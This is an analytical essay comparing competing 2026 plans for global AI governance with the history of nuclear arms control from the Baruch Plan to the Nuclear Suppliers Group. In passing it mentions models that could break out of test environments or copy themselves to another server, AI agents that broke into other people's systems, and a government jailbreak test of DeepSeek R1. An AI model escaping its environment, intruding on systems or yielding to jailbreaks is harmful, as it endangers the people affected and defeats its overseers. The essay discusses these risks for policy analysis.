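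In return, the other members would gain a way to test Chinese models before release. Many of China's leading models are open-weight, so foreign institutes can already test them without permission once they are public. But a model that can break out of a test environment is dangerous before release, while it is still in the developer's data centre. Foreign testers can examine a Chinese model at that stage only if both the developer and Beijing agree.

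## Competing plans for who writes global AI rules

Foreign testers will get access to a Chinese laboratory only under rules that Beijing accepts. By late 2026 there were six prominent plans for who should write such rules, and three of them had produced institutions. The US State Department leads Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate on supplies of chips, minerals and AI. China has founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. The United Nations has a scientific panel and a dialogue open to every member state.

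The other three are proposals. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a coalition of democracies. OpenAI wants a US-led body that includes China, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, has drafted a treaty that the United States and China would lead.

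| | Who belongs | Who decides | What members get | What outsiders face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coalition of democracies** | Democracies first, then any state that meets their standards | Each state keeps full authority over its own affairs | Chips, chip-making machines, shared defence, compatible safety rules | Adversaries get no advanced chips or machines |
| **Pax Silica** | 24 signatories by June 2026 | The State Department coordinates; the declaration is non-binding | Supply-chain projects and some American money | No formal demands; American export controls apply separately |
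| **WAICO** | 38 founding members by November 2026; open to any state | A council of members | Training, technology, joint research | No demands; they may become observers |
| **United Nations** | All 193 member states | One vote each in the General Assembly | Scientific evidence and a hearing | No state is outside |
| **OpenAI's body** | The United States, China and others | The United States would lead | Inspection of rivals' largest projects | Inspection too, if their projects are large enough |
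| **MIRI's treaty** | Any state that accepts its limits | The United States and China would lead | Continued use of existing AI, and a halt to the race | No advanced chips, and action against any state that tries to build superintelligence |

### A coalition that starts with democracies

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes that democracies share chips and chip-making machines freely with one another and deny them to adversaries. Members would adopt compatible safety rules, help defend one another against hostile AI, and reject the use of AI for repression. The coalition would start with countries that already agree on these things and admit others as they met its standards. Amodei hopes the whole world will eventually join. Until then, he wants staying out to become less and less attractive, with countries outside the coalition denied the technology.

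Under the strict safety rules he has in mind, qualified outsiders would test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A government could then block the model's release. The United States, the coalition's likely leader, has no such law. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 sets up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access before release, and it rules out compulsory licences, according to Tanner and colleagues. Until that changes, the United States would be asking new members to meet a standard it doesn't meet itself.

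Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that democracies should stay ahead in AI. The company believes the countries where developers build the strongest systems will shape the rules for everyone else. Authoritarian governments have always needed large numbers of people to watch and punish the rest, and AI could do that work instead. Anthropic also expects a close race to weaken safety, because developers would feel pressure to release models early and governments would hesitate to slow them down. It wants a lead of 12 to 24 months, and says safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when the American lead is large.

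A long lead gives a government room to be careful. With an 18-month lead, the United States could hold back its strongest models for six months and still be a year ahead, but if its lead were only a few months, the same delay could put it behind.

The claim about bargaining is weaker. Anthropic expects the lead to compound because stronger models help build their successors. A government whose lead is growing has reason to delay negotiations, and a rival that sees this has reason to catch up by other means. The rival must also believe that the leader will keep the bargain even after the leader no longer needs it. Beijing's dismissal in September of Amodei's call for a slowdown illustrates the problem. Beijing might have rejected the same call from any American executive, but Amodei was badly placed to make it because he had asked democracies three months earlier to deny China chips.

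Anthropic also argues that Chinese developers are careless, saying that only 3 of 13 leading ones had published any safety test results by 2025. In an American government test, DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. That test measured vulnerability to misuse, not loss of control. The agents that broke into other people's systems in 2026 came from four American companies, all of which would be inside the coalition. Chinese companies may have had similar incidents without disclosing them, but on the public record, the coalition would first have to address loss of control among its own members. Anthropic also competes with the Chinese developers whose chip supply it wants Washington to cut off, so the policy would serve its business as well as its principles.

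### The American grouping and the refusal of global rules

The United States already leads a different coalition from Amodei's, called Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of semiconductors, AI and rare earths. Ten partners joined at a summit in June 2026, including Germany, the Netherlands, the European Union, Chile, Panama and Kazakhstan, and Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement. Tanner and colleagues report that the State Department plans three funding agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million. These will fund a system that speeds up shipments of chips and minerals by certifying their origin, starting with a trial in Panama's ports.

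The State Department has looked for partners with something to contribute, such as Dutch chip-making machines or Chilean minerals, and has not been strict about how they are governed. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, both ruled by monarchs, signed the coalition's founding declaration in January 2026. Shared democratic values therefore explain little about the actual coalition. The declaration is about supply chains, and a country can sign it without testing any AI models.

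The US government doesn't want this group, or any other, to become a global regulator. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". He was objecting to standing bodies with authority over American companies, so the same government could open direct talks with Beijing a year later. At the June summit, 34 other countries joined the United States in a statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI.

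The United States is staying out of writing global AI rules by choice. Its absence does more damage than China's would, because the United States has far more computing power.

### What the Shanghai organisation asks of its members

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed WAICO in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. The signatories include Russia, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia, and the organisation operates outside the UN system, according to Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026). More countries signed over the following weeks, and in November China became the first to ratify the agreement, as the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026) reported.

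SESEC, a European project in Beijing that monitors Chinese standards policy, summarises the WAICO agreement in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. Any state can join. A Council makes decisions, a Secretariat carries them out, and the Council may admit other states and intergovernmental bodies as observers. Neither this summary nor the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) mentions how the Council votes. If a simple majority is enough, China needs 20 of the 38 members on its side, which should not be hard because it has most of the technology to offer. If the Council works by consensus, any member can block a rule, including a safety rule that Beijing wants.

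Safety is among WAICO's aims. The foreign ministry says that WAICO should guide AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", and SESEC mentions reducing risks. But neither describes any obligation on members, such as testing models, reporting incidents or letting inspectors into data centres. SESEC lists three priorities, which are building up poorer countries' AI skills and services, matching suppliers of AI with customers, and supporting the UN. A government that joins gains training and perhaps cheap technology, and so far appears to give up very little. WAICO is therefore easy to join, but it does nothing to stop a dangerous model.

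Many of the countries that matter most to AI have not joined. SESEC's list of the first 37 members includes no EU country, nor the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea or India. Of the ten members of the safety institutes' network, only Kenya has joined. Admission is open, so these governments have presumably chosen to stay out, though few have said why. The United States objects to global AI bodies in general. European governments may dislike an agreement that stresses national sovereignty and "civilizational diversity", because Beijing often uses such language to deflect criticism of its human rights record. India competes with China for influence in the developing world and has little reason to strengthen a Chinese organisation there.

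SESEC quotes a Chinese estimate that the 37 members account for nearly half the world's territory and population. Judging by population figures, they have about 40% of the world's people, more than two-fifths of whom live in China.

SESEC traces WAICO to the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023. That was two weeks before the Bletchley summit and more than a year before the institutes' network first met, so China's absence from the network can't have given Beijing the idea for WAICO. Later exclusions may have strengthened its case for a separate organisation. The initiative came a year after Washington imposed its first broad controls on advanced chips, and it already objected both to "exclusive groups" and to barriers in the AI supply chain.

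Western governments could learn more by asking for observer status. They would see how the Council votes and whether it ever discusses loss of control, and as non-members they wouldn't have to follow its decisions. Beijing would gain some prestige from their presence, but the information would be worth that small drawback.

### One country, one vote

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the Shanghai conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries" or companies, and that every nation needs a seat at the table (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)). Only the UN gives every nation a seat. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed, without a vote, to create the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In February 2026 it approved the panel's 40 members by 117 to 2, with the United States and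 Paraguay voting against. The defeat had little effect on Washington, because the panel has no power over any government or company.

The panel's design keeps any one country from dominating it. Members come from all five UN regions, with no more than two of the same nationality. Its co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. A government can therefore accept the panel's findings on loss of control without accepting a particular policy response, which may help China and the United States use the same report.

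The dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026. Its organisers spent six months consulting governments, companies, academics and campaigners, and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with skills, equipment and institutions) first. Most other groups ranked safety first.

Most UN members have no company near the frontier of AI development. Their officials can't make a Californian model safer, but they can train engineers and buy computers, and they fear being left behind. They rank safety lower, though they don't necessarily dismiss it, which suggests that a body with one vote per state would spend more time on building capacity than on safety. Guterres's opening speech covered autonomous weapons, child safety, access for developing countries and renewable power for data centres. The American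 delegate, a White House adviser, talked about adoption and economic growth.

The UN also moves slowly. The second dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, ten months after the first, and the General Assembly has not authorised a third. According to the panel, the size of the software tasks that AI agents can handle doubles about every four to seven months. At that rate, task size will grow by a factor of 2.7 to 5.7 between the two meetings.

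### Two plans with China inside

OpenAI's proposal would combine American leadership with Chinese membership. In May 2023, the company's leaders first suggested something like an IAEA for superintelligence, an international authority that could inspect any project above a certain size, require audits, test systems against safety standards and restrict their use. It would leave some questions to individual countries, such as what an AI is allowed to say. That limit would matter if China joined, because it would give Beijing less scope to turn safety rules into censorship.

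The IAEA is an odd model for a US-led body, since no country leads it. The outgoing board chooses some of the 35 members of the new board from the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, the wider membership elects the rest, and no member has a veto. If an AI agency worked the same way, China would qualify for a seat on technical grounds and could outvote the United States if enough other members sided with it. If the United States had firmer control, China would be a junior member, and mutual restraint might be worth only slightly more to it than if it were excluded. A more immediate difficulty is that the US government, which is meant to lead this body, rejects bodies of this kind.

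MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would give the two rivals joint leadership and require far more of everyone. It would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations (individual calculations by chips). The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or 20 times that limit, to train GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. Developers could carry out runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations under supervision, and people could keep using existing models.

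Owners would also have to declare any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A cluster of that size is hardly a threat by itself. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them running at 40% of their top speed would need about five years to reach the ceiling. But someone trying to evade the treaty could link many small clusters, or use one to test new ideas.

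States outside the agreement would lose access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. Members could also take protective action against any state, member or not, that tried to build superintelligence. This is harsher than anything in Amodei's plan because MIRI sees the danger differently. Amodei thinks democracies with a good lead can build very powerful AI safely, so the coalition can tolerate outsiders as long as it stays ahead. MIRI thinks nobody can yet build it safely, which would mean that even one country that refuses to stop endangers everyone.

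Under MIRI's plan, Washington and Beijing would write the rules together, so neither rival would be excluded, but the rest of the world would have to accept rules it had no part in writing. The two governments are a long way from this, since they have yet to say publicly which AI incidents they would report to each other.

### Can a coalition govern a danger that crosses its borders?

The main argument against Amodei's plan came within weeks. Writing for the Toda Peace Institute in Tokyo, Ryan (2026) argued in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* that a biological weapon designed with AI would threaten people whatever their government's alliances, and that a catastrophic loss of control would cross the coalition's border. Governing such dangers requires verification, so inspectors need to see the places where the risk arises, including those in countries the coalition doesn't trust.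 It also requires legitimacy, so the people expected to follow the rules need to have had some part in shaping them. Ryan thinks exclusion is especially damaging for democracies, because their claim to write the rules depends on letting others take part.

Other critics object to the rivalry itself. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* covers the same proposal. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, a reply to an earlier Amodei essay, argues that if AI is as dangerous as its makers say, competition between great powers becomes "suicidally reckless". That conclusion is hasty, because telling a government that racing is reckless won't change what it expects its rival to do.

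Ryan's argument about verification is strong. A coalition can't inspect a Chinese data centre without China's consent, and it would be asking for that consent while withholding chips. The point about legitimacy is less certain, and one of Ryan's own examples counts against it. Governments spent years negotiating inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft, even though it had taken part throughout. Ryan instead concludes from this example that designers should start work on verification early.

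A small coalition would save time only if its members already wanted the same rule. Its defenders can reply that small groups move faster, and Pax Silica did reach 24 signatories in about six months, but it requires very little of them. A binding rule on testing would have to pass through legislatures, and Amodei opens his own essay by complaining about how slowly they work.

The argument from shared values is strongest when "safety" is defined broadly. China's 2023 regulations on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values". If China helped to write a general standard for safe AI, it could press to include political obedience. It would have much less opportunity to do so in a rule about whether a model can copy itself to another server. Negotiators can reduce this risk by keeping the subject narrow, which is easier in a specialised body than at the UN or in WAICO.

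Dilution of the rules is a harder problem. Suppose that three-quarters of the danger arises inside the coalition, which matches the American share of computing power in the largest known AI supercomputers. If strict rules halve the danger among members, they remove 37.5% of the total. Rules covering every country could be a quarter weaker and remove the same amount, because they would need to cut the danger everywhere by only 37.5%. If China responds to exclusion by taking more risks, and the danger outside the coalition grows by a quarter, the coalition's net reduction falls to about 31%. Universal rules could then be more than a third weaker than the strict ones and still reduce the danger more.

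Computing power may also be the wrong measure of danger. If danger instead depends on the number of notable models, a coalition of every country except China would have accounted for only about two-thirds of it in 2025. Universal rules could then be about a third weaker than the coalition's and still reduce danger by the same amount, before counting any Chinese reaction.

On these numbers, a coalition with strict rules is much better than a universal body that imposes no duties, and WAICO looks like such a body so far. A universal body is better if China would accept most of a strict rule. It is unknown whether China would, and no government appears to have shown it a draft.

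Amodei could answer much of Ryan's criticism by splitting the plan in two. The plan now combines safety rules with chip supplies, mutual defence and a ban on AI-powered repression, so China would have to change how it governs itself before it could help decide how to test AI models. The democracies could keep chips and defence among themselves and open the safety rules to any country that agreed to follow them. They would lose some leverage, because China could have a say on safety without making political concessions. But that leverage matters only if Beijing would eventually make those concessions to join, and there is little sign that it would.

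### Countries that both powers can leave out

The divide between insiders and outsiders predates the present rivalry. The UN's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) compared seven major AI governance initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries took part in none of them. Only the G7 members took part in all seven. Pax Silica and WAICO have since brought in some newcomers, including Kazakhstan, which joined both within three weeks. But even if every EU country counts as part of Pax Silica, more than 100 of the UN's 193 members belong to neither.

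Ryan observes that developing countries appear in Amodei's essay only once, as recipients of benefits that the coalition might hand out. Yet many of them are badly exposed because their hospitals have little spare capacity for an epidemic, their power and water systems often have weak cyber defences, and their economies may depend on a few digital platforms.

Pax Silica has a place for developing countries with minerals or a useful port. WAICO admits countries whether or not they have anything to trade, and its members include Lesotho, Togo and Dominica. SESEC compares WAICO to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme, and asks whether members will have a real say or end up adopting Chinese standards. They could adopt those standards without any vote, because a ministry that accepts Chinese training, models and data centres will tend to use the tests and technical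 standards that come with them.

Relying on American companies is also risky because Washington can cut off access, as it did for weeks in 2026 with two of Anthropic's models. A foreign hospital that depended on one of them would have had no say in the decision. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight Chinese model once people have downloaded it, which makes such models attractive to poorer countries. But any user can remove the model's safeguards, which leaves the country less protected.

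The two powers may need these countries' cooperation. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their leading models on restricted American chips in South-East Asian data centres. If Washington and Beijing agreed to limit training, inspectors would need to visit sites like these, and the host governments could refuse or demand something in return. Malaysia, Indonesia and Vietnam all belong to WAICO, but membership doesn't oblige them to accept a deal China makes with another country.

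Some governments deal with the uncertainty by joining whatever they can. Kenya, a founder of WAICO, also belongs to the safety institutes' network and attended the 2026 G7 summit as a partner. Brazil, another WAICO founder, attended the summit as a partner too. This lets them be heard by both sides, and it may bring them better offers, since both powers want signatories. But the poorest countries have few diplomats and technical staff to send to so many meetings.

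Ryan wants the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks to have a central role in setting standards for testing and reporting. The United States and China are unlikely to hand over that much influence soon. They could more easily let other governments receive alerts through the incident channel they have promised each other. If an American or Chinese agent breaks into servers in Nairobi, Kenya's cybersecurity agency needs to know which servers, whether or not Kenya helped write the channel's rules.

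## Nuclear weapons: from the Baruch Plan to the Nuclear Suppliers Group

In 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up if the world accepted international control of nuclear technology. The Soviet Union rejected the terms, which American officials had drafted. In 1968 the two rivals completed a treaty to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to other countries, and in 1975 they met secretly with five other governments to agree on rules for nuclear exports. Enough time has passed to see how the countries that were left out behaved.

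Nuclear technology differs from AI in ways that limit the comparison. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that states built the first bombs in secret, whereas private companies lead AI development and much of the science is public. They add that Hiroshima had shown everyone the danger before negotiations began, and that nuclear tests are easier to detect from abroad than progress in AI. A country that can retaliate after any attack gains little from more warheads, but there is no obvious point at which stronger AI stops being worth having. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history and found the comparison useful anyway, partly because failed nuclear policies can serve as warnings. The history is probably a better guide to how governments treat rivals than to which inspection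 methods would work on software.

### A plan written in Washington

A committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, began work on the American plan in January 1946. Its task was to find the safeguards "necessary to protect this Government", and it had five consultants draft the plan. David Lilienthal, who ran a government-owned power company, led the consultants. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, was the best-known scientist among them.

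In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and their fellow consultants (1946) proposed an international authority that would own the uranium mines and run every plant capable of producing bomb material. They thought a ban policed by inspectors would not be enough. Most of the steps needed to make reactor fuel are also steps towards a bomb, so an inspector in a national plant would have to guess what its owners intended. Under the proposal, the discovery that anyone else was running a plant capable of producing bomb material would itself be a warning. The authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that no country would be far ahead if the system collapsed. The consultants estimated that a government that seized the plants on its soil would need about a year to build a threatening number of bombs, during which other countries could go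 to war.

The consultants did not want to include a timetable. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, they feared that a schedule implying distrust would give the plan a "made-in-America stamp". Acheson's committee insisted on one because the United States was sending its soldiers home while the Soviet Union kept a large army, and the bomb offset that imbalance. The consultants then wrote a general timetable that started with the authority taking charge of the world's uranium but did not say when the United States would stop making bombs. Acheson's covering letter left that decision to the American government.

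### What Baruch changed

President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an elderly financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and changed their plan. His version left private companies a larger role in mining and refining. His changes on punishment caused the most trouble.

In his speech of 14 June 1946, *The Baruch Plan*, Baruch (1946) demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for any country that broke the agreement. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China could each veto action by the UN Security Council, and Baruch wanted them to give up that veto on nuclear matters. He reasoned that a government might build a bomb within 12 months of seizing a plant, which would leave no time for a long debate.

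Acheson, Lilienthal and their colleagues had unanimously opposed the idea as unworkable. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann also thought the veto hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, and a UN vote would not settle that. But the veto mattered a good deal to Moscow. Washington had also wanted a veto when governments drafted the UN Charter in 1945, since Congress would not let other countries send American troops into battle. A year later it wanted an exception for atomic weapons, the one subject on which it expected the Soviet Union to be the offender.

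Baruch also confirmed that countries would have to agree on a system of control and punishments, and put it into operation, before the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had, and hand over what it knew about producing atomic energy. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a draft treaty that reversed this order.

| | Acheson and Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
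|---|---|---|---|
| **First step** | The authority surveys and takes control of uranium | The same | All countries ban atomic weapons |
| **American bombs** | Given up at a later stage, with no date | Given up once controls and punishments work | Destroyed within three months |
| **Dangerous plants** | The authority owns and runs them | The authority owns or manages them | Countries keep them, and a committee studies how to check compliance |
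| **Punishment** | Left to governments | Security Council, with no veto | National laws, and the Security Council with its veto |

Each order would have put one side at greater risk. Baruch's would have required the Soviet Union to reveal its uranium deposits and the state of its research while American factories went on producing bombs. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, told Truman that these were the only two cards the Soviet Union held, and that the United States wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue the game. Gromyko's would have required the United States to destroy its weapons before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. Truman wrote to Baruch in July that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure nobody else could arm. That month the American navy tested two atomic bombs at Bikini.

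### The vote of December 1946

The Soviet Union had a seat on the commission but saw the American plan only after Washington had settled it. Washington had agreed on its general approach with Britain and Canada in November 1945, a month before raising it with Moscow. The United States could also count on the support of most of the commission's twelve members. The Soviet physicist Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, who advised Gromyko's delegation, expected any international authority to be American in practice.

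Time's *Atomic Age The Inflexibles* reported in December that even Britain, Canada and the Netherlands wanted the United States to be more flexible, and that only Australia and Brazil supported Baruch's demand for an immediate showdown. Baruch accepted a Canadian compromise on the wording but kept the provision on the veto. The commission approved its report on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. According to a cable from the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), Gromyko objected that the report did not put the new authority under the Security Council, that its proposals on the veto amounted to rewriting the Charter, and that a ban on the bomb should have come first.

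The vote was a diplomatic victory for Baruch, but it did not produce an agreement. The Security Council, where Moscow had a veto, sent the matter back to the commission. The commission reported an impasse in 1948, after more than 200 meetings by the IAEA's count. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. American estimates of how long that would take had ranged from 5 to 25 years, and the longer ones had encouraged officials to think they could wait for Moscow to accept their terms.

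### Would Stalin have accepted better terms?

Wu lists several ways in which Washington made it easier for Moscow to refuse the plan. American officials paid little attention to what Moscow could accept, never said which controls would have to be working before they gave up the bomb, and expected others to trust their promise to do so. The quarrel over the veto let the Soviet Union reject the plan without discussing whether foreign inspectors could enter its territory. In 1947 Moscow offered to let the control agency take some decisions by majority vote "in appropriate cases", and nobody pressed it to say which ones.

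Stalin also softened his position slightly in the autumn of 1946, in an exchange of cables that the historian David Holloway describes in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Skobeltsyn had warned that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to reject any verification. In November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, suggested proposing permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, and Stalin agreed within two days. Holloway cautions that this does not mean either man wanted a deal. A more reasonable-sounding alternative would also have helped them deny Washington a propaganda victory.

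The main evidence that Stalin would have refused any agreement is the Soviet bomb programme, which he turned into a crash effort in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. But a leader willing to accept a fair agreement might have done the same as insurance. Gromyko gave more direct evidence forty years later, when he said that Stalin would not have abandoned the Soviet bomb project. Gromyko added that Stalin knew Truman meant to keep America's atomic weapons too. This leaves open the possibility that the two countries were in an assurance game, in which each would have held back if it had trusted the other to do the same.

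Zaidi and Dafoe give better grounds for doubting that possibility. According to the historians they cite, Stalin did not seem to fear an arms race, thought the Soviet Union could catch up, and opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning several causes would each have been enough. Truman's letter about the gun suggests that one of those causes was in Washington. Better terms would therefore probably not have produced an agreement in 1946, but they might still have produced information. If the United States had offered to stop making bombs on the day Soviet uranium surveys began, it would have kept its existing weapons and learned whether Moscow objected to the order of steps or to inspectors.

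### A treaty the rivals wrote together

By the end of 1964 Britain, France and China had also tested bombs, and American officials feared that many more countries would follow. The United States and the Soviet Union could by then devastate each other, and neither had a monopoly to defend. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues' view that the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable and both saw a benefit in stopping others. The superpowers were no longer asking each other to disarm first, and the concessions would come mostly from countries without the bomb.

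The United States and the Soviet Union jointly chaired a disarmament committee in Geneva, and each submitted a draft treaty in 1965. Moscow mainly wanted to keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands. Washington also wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but it was promoting a NATO fleet that would carry nuclear missiles under shared control, partly to give West Germany a role. The Soviet Union would not accept a treaty that allowed this. The United States dropped the plan for the fleet, and the Soviet Union tolerated the American bombs already in West Germany, as long as Americans kept control of them. In August 1967 the two delegations submitted separate but identical drafts that left the article on inspections blank. They filled it in the following January, after agreeing on wording that let Western Europe's nuclear inspectorate work alongside the IAEA.

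So far the United States and the Soviet Union had mainly served their own interests. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which covered both of them as well as Britain, France and China. These five may keep their weapons but must not pass them on. All other members promise never to acquire any and accept IAEA inspection. In 1965 the UN General Assembly had asked for a balance of obligations between the two groups, and the countries without weapons used the Geneva talks to press for it.

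The non-nuclear states obtained two articles in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Article IV recognises every member's right to peaceful nuclear technology and promises the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge. Article VI, which was missing from the 1967 drafts, commits all members to "negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament. It sets no deadline and does not require any state to destroy warheads. Like Baruch, the nuclear powers were offering to disarm at an unspecified time.

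Most governments accepted this promise although Stalin had not. Few of them could have built a bomb soon, and many were more afraid of a neighbour getting one. Some also had a superpower's protection, and any member could leave on three months' notice. In June 1968 the General Assembly endorsed the treaty by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, and it came into force in 1970. About 190 states have since joined. But the complaint about Article VI persists, and several of the treaty's five-yearly review conferences have ended without an agreed document.

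### Why China and France stayed out until 1992

China and France could both have joined the treaty as recognised nuclear powers and kept their bombs, but they stayed away for different reasons. France left its seat in Geneva empty because President Charles de Gaulle objected to the superpowers settling the world's affairs between themselves. It abstained in the 1968 vote and said it would behave as though it had signed. It did not always do so. In the 1970s it agreed to sell Pakistan a plant for extracting plutonium, a bomb material, from used fuel, then abandoned the sale under American pressure.

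The government in Beijing had no seat in the treaty negotiations. The United States had helped to keep it out of the United Nations, where Taiwan held China's place until 1971. Beijing also knew that the treaty was partly meant to stop countries like itself from acquiring nuclear weapons. In 1963, a year before China's first test, President John F. Kennedy had an envoy ask the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, whether Moscow would help to prevent a Chinese bomb, but Khrushchev was not interested. Beijing denounced the finished treaty as a plot by the superpowers to preserve their nuclear monopoly.

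China undermined nonproliferation while it was outside the treaty by secretly agreeing to build a reactor in Algeria and by helping Pakistan with its bomb. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who led Pakistan's enrichment programme, later wrote that China had supplied a weapon design and 50 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in the early 1980s. Resentment of the treaty can't be the whole explanation, because China had good reason to arm Pakistan, its partner against India, anyway. But if China had been a member, it would have broken a promise, and other members would have had a legal basis for complaint.

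France and China both joined the treaty in 1992. The Cold War was over, inspectors had uncovered Iraq's secret bomb programme, and France's announcement in June 1991 that it would join had left China as the only recognised nuclear power not committed to doing so. Beijing was also trying to repair its reputation after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. China's conduct did not change immediately. In 1995 a Chinese state company sold Pakistan magnets for uranium centrifuges, and China promised to stop helping uninspected nuclear plants only the following year, after Washington had threatened sanctions. Existing members gave up little by letting China in, since the treaty had always allowed it to join as a nuclear power.

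### The secret meetings in London

India had sat on the Geneva committee that discussed the NPT, and it disliked the result. Because it had not tested a bomb before 1967, it could join only by giving up the option of nuclear weapons, while China, which had defeated it in a border war in 1962, could keep its own. India chose to stay out of the treaty, but other countries had set the terms.

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device in the Rajasthan desert and called the explosion peaceful. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied, using heavy water (a material that helps sustain the reaction) from the United States. India had promised both countries to use their help for peaceful purposes. Canada suspended nuclear cooperation within days. The test also alarmed the Soviet Union, which was India's friend and main arms supplier but did not want more nuclear powers.

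Seven governments began meeting in London in 1975: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan. They kept the meetings secret, partly because France did not want to appear to be joining a cartel. They agreed on a list of nuclear goods that they would export only if the buyer accepted IAEA inspection of those goods and promised not to use them in an explosive. They also agreed to be cautious about selling plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. Any country could still get around the rules by buying from a supplier outside the group, so Soviet membership mattered. The group had grown to 15 by the time it published its guidelines in 1978, and it later became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG).

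The NSG's members are supplier countries that write the rules for their own exports. Developing countries that had signed the NPT objected that a few exporters had privately narrowed the exchange of technology promised in Article IV. They had accepted inspections in return for that promise, and now faced conditions they had no part in writing. India had less standing to make this objection because it had refused to sign the treaty.

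The rules became much harder on India in 1992, when the Nuclear Suppliers Group decided that a buyer not recognised as a nuclear-weapon state must accept inspection of all its nuclear plants, including those it had built itself. India refused because it used some of its plants to make bomb material.

### Did exclusion slow India down?

Foreign restrictions affected India's power reactors first. Canada had been helping to build two in Rajasthan. The first took about eight years to build, from 1965 to the start of commercial operation in 1973. The second, unfinished when Canada withdrew, took 13 years and opened in 1981. India had to learn to make parts it had expected to buy. In the 1980s its government aimed for 10,000 megawatts of nuclear power by 2000, but it reached little more than a quarter of that. The restrictions can't explain the whole shortfall, since India's planners had been too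 optimistic even before 1974, and heavy cost overruns were common in countries that faced no such restrictions.

The clearest evidence concerns fuel, because India has little good uranium of its own. In *Fissile Materials in South Asia* (2006), Zia Mian and colleagues estimated that India mined about 300 tonnes a year, while its uninspected reactors and weapons programme needed about 475. In the year to March 2009, India's power reactors ran at only 50% of capacity, according to their state-owned operator. The NSG had lifted its ban on sales to India in September 2008, and imports began soon afterwards. By the year to March 2012, the reactors were running at 79% of capacity, so the same reactors would have produced over 50% more electricity. New Indian mines also helped, but they probably do not account for most of so quick a recovery.

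The restrictions also made India's existing policy of self-reliance more urgent and harder for its critics in Delhi to oppose. Homi Bhabha, who founded the nuclear programme, had planned in the 1950s for India to eventually run its reactors on thorium, a nuclear fuel it has in large deposits, and India had opened a plant to extract plutonium a decade before the 1974 test. Under the restrictions, India developed its own version of the Canadian reactor, built plants to make heavy water, and in 1985 started up Dhruva, a larger research reactor that became a main source of weapons plutonium. Because Dhruva had no foreign supplier, no foreign government could demand inspections or threaten to cut off parts.

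The export rules did much less to stop India from building nuclear weapons. India waited 24 years before testing again, but politics explains the delay better than a lack of equipment. Prime Minister P. V. Narasimha Rao's government was preparing a test in 1995 when American satellites detected the preparations, and the United States persuaded it not to go ahead. India tested five devices in May 1998. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put its arsenal at about 180 warheads in January 2025. The export rules may have kept that number down by making uranium scarce.

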